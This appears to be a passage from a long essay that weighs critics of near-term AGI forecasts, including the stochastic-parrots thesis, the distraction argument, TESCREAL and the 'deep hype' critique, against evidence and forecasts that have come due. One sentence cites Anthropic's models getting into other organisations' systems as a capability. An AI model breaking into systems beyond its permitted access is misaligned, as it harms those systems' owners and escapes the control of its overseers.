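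Gebru's criticism is mostly about motive. The summary of an October interview in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her as saying that Musk, Altman and Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. A month later she gave a fuller account to Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She reads the warnings as a coded message that the machine god will bring utopia if the right people control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks the companies were stepping up this rhetoric because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares, and adds that they were now using it "as an excuse not to IPO".

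Anthropic went public two weeks later, but Gebru's account would have fitted a postponement equally well, which makes it hard to test. Her own recollections also count against a financial motive, since she remembers Musk making his comparison with climate change to her in 2015, long before the share sales. She attributes his fear to the way billionaires see the world, which is a different explanation from marketing.

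Bender and Gebru also have a stake in the debate. Both have published books that argue against the industry, and their reputations are tied to the phrase "stochastic parrots". But they held their view before they wrote the books, as Musk held his before the share sales, and in both cases the evidence about the technology is more useful to examine than their motives.

### Does a lack of understanding limit what a model can do?

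A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. In the central passage of their 2021 paper, Bender and her co-authors deny that a language model's text is grounded in an intention to communicate, any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through this passage line by line in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests.

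The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Bender argues that people understand a sentence by considering what the speaker knows and believes, and what the speaker thinks the listener knows, and then working out what the speaker must have been trying to convey, rather than by unpacking a meaning stored in the words. On her account, people do the same with text from a machine, and so imagine a mind that isn't there.

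Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. If a user typed "You hate me", it could ask what made them think so. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender says today's chatbots are more complex but fundamentally still only manipulate linguistic form.

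This is a good explanation of why someone might overrate a chatbot after a conversation with it, and it undercuts any forecast that relies on such impressions. To count against the arrival of AGI, though, the argument needs a further premise:

1. Language models only manipulate linguistic form.
2. A system that only manipulates linguistic form does not understand anything.
3. A system that does not understand anything cannot match people in nearly all cognitive tasks.
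4. Therefore, language models will not become AGI.

Bender argues for the first two premises. Only the third limits performance, and its plausibility depends on what "understand" means. If understanding requires an intention to communicate, it is unclear why a system without one could not do research or write software, since a pocket calculator has no such intention and still multiplies faster than any mathematician. If understanding requires a model of the world good enough to get unfamiliar cases right, the third premise looks reasonable, but the claim that language models don't understand becomes a prediction about what they will get wrong.

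Bender has made claims that sound like such predictions. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is false. A Magic 8 Ball picks stock answers at random, so it does about as well as a coin toss on yes-or-no questions and will never write a working program. She may instead mean that nothing in the model aims at truth, so its right and wrong answers come from the same process. That may be true, but such a process can still be right 99 times out of 100.

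Bender's encyclopedia article has a better example, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the protestors. A program that translates the sentence into French has to choose between them, because French pronouns mark gender. Bender accepts that surface patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but says that the general case requires understanding and social knowledge. Today's chatbots handle sentences like these routinely. Either they have some of the understanding that Bender says they lack, or surface patterns are usually enough, and which of these is true makes little difference to a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

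Harder tests have had similar results. By 2026 AI systems had proved open conjectures in mathematics. The ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see a mind behind a program's output, cannot account for this, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Nor does it explain how Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems. The parrot thesis was wrong if it implied that language models could not do such things. Otherwise it may still be true, but it is not evidence against near-term AI forecasts.

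Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing AI systems by what people build and use them to do, and avoiding grand metaphors about cognition. This advice is sensible and easy to apply to the forecasts. For example, "By 2029, companies will sell software that does nearly all the work people now do at a computer" does not mention minds. This forecast is slightly narrower than most definitions of AGI, but if it came true, few people would care that the software did not understand what it was doing.

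Two other points in Bender's article bear more directly on the forecasts. The first is her argument that the label "AI" makes separate, purpose-built products look like one machine that can learn anything. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that matches photographs of faces are indeed separate, purpose-built products. But a single language model now translates, writes code and does mathematics, which is one reason people began to expect general AI.

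She also points out that claims about a model's abilities extrapolate from its scores on particular tests. A model might pass a law exam and still be useless in a law firm. Dung's case for the arrival premise relies partly on benchmark scores, so this point weakens it. But Bender goes too far when she calls such claims unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain many decades before anyone knew how. Her objection also has less force when the test is a real work task, such as fixing a bug in a program that people use.

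Gebru's word "unreliable" seems to me a more promising basis for scepticism about short timelines than "parrot", because it describes performance. If an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. With 99% reliability per step, it will finish the longer task about 37% of the time. So a system can look impressive in a demonstration and still be a long way from doing a month of someone's work. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, for example by running the code they have written, so the real numbers will be better. Critics and forecasters can both measure how quickly reliability is improving without first agreeing on what understanding is.

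### The Distraction Argument

The claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms has mostly appeared in newspapers, blogs and interviews. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected several versions and reconstructed them as a single "Distraction Argument":

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
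   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that discussing existential risk distracts from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether discussing existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

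Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that extinction warnings caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people who worry about extinction. More investment also doesn't necessarily take attention away from present harms.

On executives, they reply that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and that executives are prominent because of their money and power. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products. I think this last point helps them less than they suggest. If companies usually play down risks, it is odd that AI companies advertise theirs, and the critics at least have an explanation.

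They see limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google, which withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, and OpenAI, which according to whistleblowers used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks. Two examples do not establish much, and the critics' case has grown stronger since, because Amodei's 2026 essays are largely about systems that do not exist yet.

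The evidence on politicians comes from 2023 and 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Here too, the critics could now cite the bill that Sanders and Casar have announced, which would ban superintelligence.

The second premise depends on the assumption that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose, and because rules for present systems may also reduce future risks. They accept that there can be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want to clean up training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. They conclude that the claims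 behind the argument are "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that started the dispute. As with Amodei and Hassabis, this affiliation is a reason to check what the paper leaves out. The evidence it cites is public, but its reasoning has a gap. Interest in present harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without the extinction warnings. Ruling this out requires comparing people who have heard the warnings with similar people who have not.

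### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

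Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

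If extinction headlines distract, the people who read them should be less concerned about present harms than the control group. The estimates for present harms were:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
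| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means a difference this large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction to what distraction would produce, although only one of them is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, just misses the usual 0.05 threshold and did not reappear in the larger third study. The extinction headlines did make participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

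The paper's title slightly overstates these results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments also test only one way distraction could happen, because they measure what people say just after reading a few headlines. Bender worries about regulators, who have limited time and staff. Newspapers have limited space too, so putting extinction on the front page means moving another story off it. Participants in the experiments didn't have to give up a story about present harms to make room for one about extinction. A better test of Bender's version would look at what legislators and journalists dropped after the extinction warnings of 2023 or 2026.

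Extinction may compete poorly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's post spread so widely, so their claim about mobilisation may need revising.

Even if the warnings do draw some attention away from present harms, that could be justified if the danger is large enough. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price also has a stake in the debate, but the principle is ordinary safety practice. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one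 serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the whole species.

Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that compared talk of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand that benefits technology firms. He notes that people who dislike a warning often attack the motives of the person giving it, and thinks good institutions ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

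Under Price's principle, anyone who wants regulators to disregard extinction entirely must be almost certain that it won't happen, though the principle doesn't make AGI any more likely to arrive by 2029. The parrot thesis cannot justify that near-certainty, since it is compatible with language models that prove theorems and break into computers.

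## Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI

Gebru also makes a historical argument about whether boosters and doomers came to expect superhuman AI independently or took the belief from the same movement. This argument could matter more to the forecasts than the parrot thesis does.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in AI treat building AGI as an obvious goal. The acronym stands for seven movements:

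- Transhumanists want people to use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, a libertarian group who wanted intelligence and lifespans to expand without limit.
- Singularitarians expect AI that improves itself to surpass humanity, after which change will become too fast to follow.
- Cosmists, in the modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, want humans to merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
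- Rationalists try to reason better, and gather around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, partly because far more people could live then than are alive now.

Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL to shorten the draft, which had to keep listing the movements each person belonged to. Torres's example in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is Nick Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. He also ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation.

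### Ancestry and money

According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures in the movements, collected investigative reporting on who funded which projects, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They use this material to argue that the movements share origins, many members and a vision of the future, and that they shaped the companies now trying to build AGI.

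Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies back to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres see modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, which would use genetic engineering and other new technologies instead of selective breeding. Its supporters say they do not share the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this. Their evidence includes messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future.

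The link to eugenics that Gebru and Torres describe is a reason to be wary of letting people who hold these ideologies decide what a good future looks like, but it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", also introduced correlation to statistics, and epidemiologists rely on it without sharing his views on who should have children.

The financial links are more relevant. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sets them out from the paper:

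| Organisation | Founded | Links to the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Yudkowsky founded it; the billionaire Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million |
| DeepMind | 2010 | Early money came from Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn; Hassabis secured Thiel's investment after that year's Singularity Summit |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion; Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, later gave $30 million |
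| Anthropic | 2021 | It raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist |

Even the name "artificial general intelligence" comes from this background. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as the title of a book Goertzel was editing.

The funding is good evidence that people close to these movements paid for AGI research when few others would. Gebru remembers that a decade earlier the people who talked this way were on the fringe of the field, and that many researchers laughed at Musk's warnings. The hope of profit doesn't fully explain why someone would back a project most experts found ridiculous, though venture capitalists sometimes make such bets. A belief that AGI was possible and would transform the world explains it better.

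Ideology may no longer be needed to explain the race to build AGI. In Truthdig's 2023 article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", but calls the ideologies an equally integral part of the explanation. AI companies now have so much revenue that investors with no interest in posthumans or space colonies have plenty of reason to fund them.

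### An argument about testing

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it.
2. AGI has no defined use, because its builders want it to do any task under any conditions.
3. So nobody can adequately test whether AGI is safe.

Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. A translation program is easier to assess, since fluent speakers can check its translations. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools of that kind, with defined tasks and matching safety protocols.

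They worry that the pursuit of AGI diverts money from such tools. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors had withdrawn because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. In fact, the large models performed poorly in those languages.

None of the premises concerns eugenics, longtermism or anyone's motives, so the argument would be equally strong whatever the founders of AGI companies believed. People on the other side of the debate have reached a similar conclusion. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can safely test, and Bengio signed the pause letter that Gebru and her colleagues criticised.

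As stated, the conclusion seems too strong. A hospital can test a general model on the one job it wants done, such as summarising patients' notes, without testing everything else the model can do. The argument is stronger against releasing a general system to millions of people, who will find uses for it that no tester thought of.

The argument about testing also gives no reason to expect AGI later, because companies can build systems they can't test properly. If anything, it supports worries about extinction, because developers who can't test a system properly are less likely to notice that it is misaligned.

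### What the paper says about the arrival of AGI

In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres call AGI "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen". They criticise researchers for pursuing it "without seriously questioning whether such a system can and should be built". Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres also say earlier attempts to build AGI were largely unsuccessful, and deny that the race to build it is really a scientific or engineering project.

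*The TESCREAL Bundle* is sceptical in tone about whether AGI can be built, but neither its abstract nor Jaiswal's summary gives a date for AGI, a probability, or an argument that it is impossible. Earlier failures to build AGI are some evidence that it is hard, but attempts to build a flying machine also failed until one succeeded. On its web page about the paper, DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, describes the question as how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to pursue it. The answer to that question doesn't depend on how far away AGI is.

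Some readers have drawn broader conclusions from the paper. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism*, calls the quest for AGI "hallucinatory" and says that the investment rests on deeply flawed understandings of technology and society. Morris may be right about the technology, but a history of who funded whom cannot establish that. Gebru encourages the inference to some extent, since she told the Truthdig audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype". She bases that advice on her technical criticisms of language models, which have to be judged separately from the history of eugenics.

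Someone can accept the whole history and still fear advanced technology, as Torres does. Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, which could be worthwhile just to stop the harm that failed attempts do. But Torres has also written that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it, and that is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of dangerous technology is all hype.

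In Tech Policy Press' *Through to Thriving*, Gebru denies that technology has any "natural progression". She thinks that what gets built depends on who has the resources to carry out what they imagine. This is a good reply to anyone who calls AGI inevitable, and it bears on Dung's second premise, that someone will build dangerous AI if humanity is capable of it. But it does not favour a late date for AGI, because if resources largely decide which technologies exist, AGI is more likely now that some of the richest companies are spending heavily on it.

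### One label for people who disagree

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is a detailed reply published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will help determine humanity's future. American Republicans and Democrats would look similar to a medieval peasant in the same way, since both believe in elections and free speech.

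Brennan objects that Torres goes from these shared assumptions to treating the seven movements as one ideology, as if anyone who accepted one accepted the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and some donate money for malaria nets.

Torres adds to the problem by defining "TESCREAList" in two ways. The term first means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later in the same article it means anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second group is much larger and includes people who have merely taken a grant from one movement and attended another's conferences. Evidence that the AI companies' founders belonged to this larger group does not show that they endorsed most or all of the bundle.

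Gebru and Torres reply to some of this. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. Torres says that doomers and accelerationists disagree mostly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and that both want much the same future, with digital minds, space colonies and immortality.

That is a fair answer to the question of whether the future they want is good, but it doesn't help with forecasts, because forecasts consist of the probabilities that Torres sets aside.

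The movements do not agree about dates either. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, predicts the Singularity for 2045, while Yudkowsky once wrongly predicted it for 2025. Soares, who now runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. These forecasts are not all of the same event, but they differ enough to show that belonging to the movement does not commit anyone to a particular year. So membership cannot explain why Hassabis forecasts two to three years rather than twenty, though it may explain why he took AGI seriously when most of the field did not.

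Longtermism is an especially poor explanation of short timelines. If the future could contain 10⁵⁸ people, a figure of Bostrom's, reducing the probability of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. A longtermist who trusted this arithmetic would have reason to work on AI even if AGI were very unlikely and centuries away. Yet Brennan points out that hardly anyone reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of AGI, and that people who worry about AGI generally expect it soon. Brennan concludes that the dispute with Torres is really about facts, because people who think AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change.

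This goes a little too far. A movement can affect its members' factual beliefs by influencing which arguments they hear and which conclusions earn them respect or a job. But to show that this has happened, a critic would have to find the mistake in the factual arguments.

Another warning comes from researchers who share many of the critics' concerns. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, want the public to have a democratic say in what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. But they name Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". They find that people who write about AGI disagree about what it would be:

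- OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee.
- Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months.
- Two prominent AI researchers wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

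A forecast of "AGI by 2029" could be right under one of these definitions and wrong under another. For example, OpenAI's definition does not require a robot that makes coffee. A critic who treats all the forecasters as followers of one creed is likely to miss this, and may refute a claim that a particular forecaster never made. Gebru and Torres know that the definitions conflict, since their testing argument relies on it, but the conflict also makes it harder to see the race as the pursuit of a single ideological goal.

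The goal of AGI also has roots in early AI research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the ambition to match human intelligence to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, more than three decades before the Extropians organised. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed the field, and who wanted to return to its original aim. The movements in the bundle seem to have revived this goal and found money for it rather than invented it.

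### One witness or several?

The history is most useful against the argument that early warnings about AI independently confirm the companies' forecasts. This argument goes further than Krueger's point that the warnings are older than the companies that now repeat them. On this argument, a small non-profit with nothing to sell said that superhuman AI was coming, and years later the companies with the best view of the technology independently reached the same conclusion.

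But if the companies grew out of a movement that already expected AGI, this counts the same testimony twice. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within some period, and hears three experts predict that it will. Each expert is twice as likely to make this prediction if it is true as if it is false. If the experts reached their views independently, each prediction doubles the odds, from 1:4 to 1:2, then 1:1, then 2:1, and the probability rises to 67%. If the second and third experts adopted the first's view, only the first doubling is justified, and the probability should rise only to 33%.

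The AI companies and the movements are somewhere between these extremes. Legg took part in discussions of AGI years before he co-founded DeepMind, so his expectation of AGI is probably not independent of Goertzel's. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced Musk before he co-founded OpenAI. The funders overlap too. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre where Huw Price worked on existential risk, so the views of these three organisations should not be counted as three independent opinions.

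But an investment does not show where a belief came from. Hassabis may have gone to the Singularity Summit because he already wanted to build AGI and knew people there might pay for it. Training the models has also given the companies information that the early movement lacked. An executive who first heard of AGI from Yudkowsky can still have good evidence from scaling laws. The double-counting objection removes only the extra weight a reader might give to agreement.

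Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, are harder to discount. Torres recalls that longtermists struggled for years to interest them in superintelligence, and Gebru agrees that neither belonged to the bundle of ideologies. Both now warn about superintelligence. Gebru attributes the change to personal connections. She says that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and points out that a former student of Hinton's co-founded OpenAI. If these connections alone persuaded them, their support adds little. But both had heard the idea long before without being persuaded, and the models had improved enormously in the meantime. Experts who change their minds after seeing new evidence lend a claim more support than people who believed it all along, so the reason Hinton and Bengio changed theirs is important, and Gebru's account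 of the timing does not settle it.

Torres gives three reasons for abandoning longtermism: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how earlier utopian movements had turned violent. These may be good reasons to reject longtermism, but none of them is about whether anyone can build AGI, so Torres's departure is not evidence against forecasts of near-term AGI.

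Critics can also count the same testimony twice. Gebru wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Bender and *The TESCREAL bundle* with Torres, and their later books and interviews build on that shared work. When all three dismiss superintelligence as hype, they are giving fewer than three independent opinions.

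## Forecasts as investment promises, and what happened when their dates came

Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can compare it with what happened, so it matters less how many people independently supported it. Some academics argue that AGI forecasts escape this test. They describe these forecasts as promises to investors that keep bringing in money because nobody can ever say they have failed.

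### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the most developed version of this argument. With ordinary hype, a new product raises expectations, investors rush in for fear of missing out, and disappointment follows if the product falls short. "Deep hype" lasts longer, because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. This makes the promise "nearly impossible to verify in the present". The mechanism has four parts:

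1. The goal is vague. Researchers disagree about what "general" means in AGI, so investors with quite different hopes can all support it. A narrow technology such as insulin has less room for this, and recovers less easily from a failure.
2. The date is near enough to make investors and governments hurry, but uncertain enough that nobody has to answer for it soon.
3. Executives fill the gap with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that they present with the authority of science. One example is Altman's claim that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically.
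4. Venture capitalists, who look for a few enormous successes, fund the story. The funding makes the story more believable, which attracts more funding.

In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest private funding round for a technology start-up up to that point, although AGI had no agreed definition. Belsunces Gonçalves also mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits, which can be verified but is a strange measure of intelligence.

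The argument about vagueness is sound, and stronger than the one about dates. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but lists dates from several executives without matching them to any funding rounds. One of those dates counts against the claim because it hasn't shifted. Shane Legg of DeepMind estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same estimate in 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's yearly collection of forecasts. Hassabis's estimate moved closer during 2026. Neither man's date looks like the "ever-receding technological horizon" that the theory describes, although Elon Musk's does.

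Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". This assumes what the forecasters dispute. A handful of works support the assumption by arguing that current methods cannot produce general intelligence, and the whole case against the forecasts would depend on them. If AGI is feasible, the same cycle of promises and funding could end with somebody building it.

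### Amodei on prophets

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how two such promises from the autumn of 2024 work as pieces of writing. They are Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer.

Amodei begins by explaining why he had said little about the benefits of AI. He writes that companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about those benefits, and that he dislikes it when AI leaders describe their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could prevent Alzheimer's, eliminate most cancer, double the human lifespan and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Barkett calls this a "self-exemption move", because criticising grand prophecy first makes Amodei's own sound more reasonable.

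Barkett argues that the preface differs from a careful author's ordinary hedging because a real hedge narrows the claims that follow, whereas Amodei's are as large as they would have been without it. That seems right about the preface but unfair to the essay as a whole, which also discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slowness of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett accepts that this discussion is a real attempt at analysis, but treats it mostly as a way of making the predictions look calculated. Yet stating the limits gives readers specific claims they can dispute, which a prophecy would not.

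Barkett finds that both essays also present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without letting them change the conclusion, and describe a future that seems to need the author's company while saying nothing about its competitors or revenue. Altman and Amodei are rivals with good reason to sound different, so Barkett infers that their companies' position pushes them to tell the same story. Two essays are weak evidence for this, and the two men may simply believe similar things.

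Barkett writes that "the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong", and that the public should have more say in a future that two companies are describing on its behalf. However, the analysis points to a forecast that fits the theory of deep hype. Amodei's five to ten years of medical progress begin only when powerful AI arrives, so any delay in its arrival also delays the deadline for the cures.

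### The assumptions in 81 papers

*AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), examines academic papers on existential risk from AI rather than company essays. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 results, 45 of them duplicates. They read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers that were in English and mainly about existential risk. While reading these in full, they dropped 29 that did not meet the criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

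The dates in these papers vary so much that Bareis and colleagues doubt they are useful. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Dung's deadline is 2100, and another author gives a 5% chance of AGI within a few years. Some papers predict that AGI will arrive suddenly, with little warning.

Probability calculations are "very widespread" in the sample. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers create an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make their authors look like experts on the future. They also find that many papers assume, without much argument, that AI will become conscious or sentient as its algorithms improve. Hardly any of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics.

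The point about consciousness is good, because a paper that makes danger depend on consciousness takes on an assumption it doesn't need. The point about material conditions is too sweeping, since Dung's paper, which the review cites, relies on a projection of computing costs and spending. The review also summarises its results with phrases like "many papers" and "few papers", so a reader cannot tell how many of the 81 have each fault. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish mostly outside these databases.

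They conclude that these risks are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. The omissions don't establish that, because an argument that doesn't discuss the supply of chips is incomplete, but chips may still be plentiful. Evidence of a bottleneck would be stronger support, and the review cites one author who offers some, the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that hardware is improving more slowly and that research is becoming less productive.

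The review does little to support the theory that forecasts are investment promises. A date of 2061 or 2100 would be unlikely to attract investors, and most of the 81 papers come from academics. The review's complaint about numbers is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about deep hype. Giving a probability and a date may make a forecaster sound more authoritative than the evidence justifies, but it also allows critics to say later that the forecast was wrong.

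### Forecasts that have come due

Company leaders have made many forecasts with short deadlines, and several of those deadlines have passed:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | "vastly smarter" AI within five years | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed: about half of the code at his own company a month later |
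| Amodei, March 2025 | Within a year, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it | March 2026 | True of some engineers, but not of his company as a whole |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Correct, and too cautious |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Goal of an "automated research intern" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

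So people can check at least some of these forecasts, contrary to the claim that nobody can. Checking them takes some work, and Amodei's forecast about code shows why.

Amodei made the forecast at a public event and did not say whose code he meant, according to the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the forecast about seven months later in the organisation's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He reads the forecast charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone, and counts only code that engineers had merged, meaning accepted into the company's shared codebase. He estimates that AI was writing about 50% of that code, though a few teams had reached 90%.

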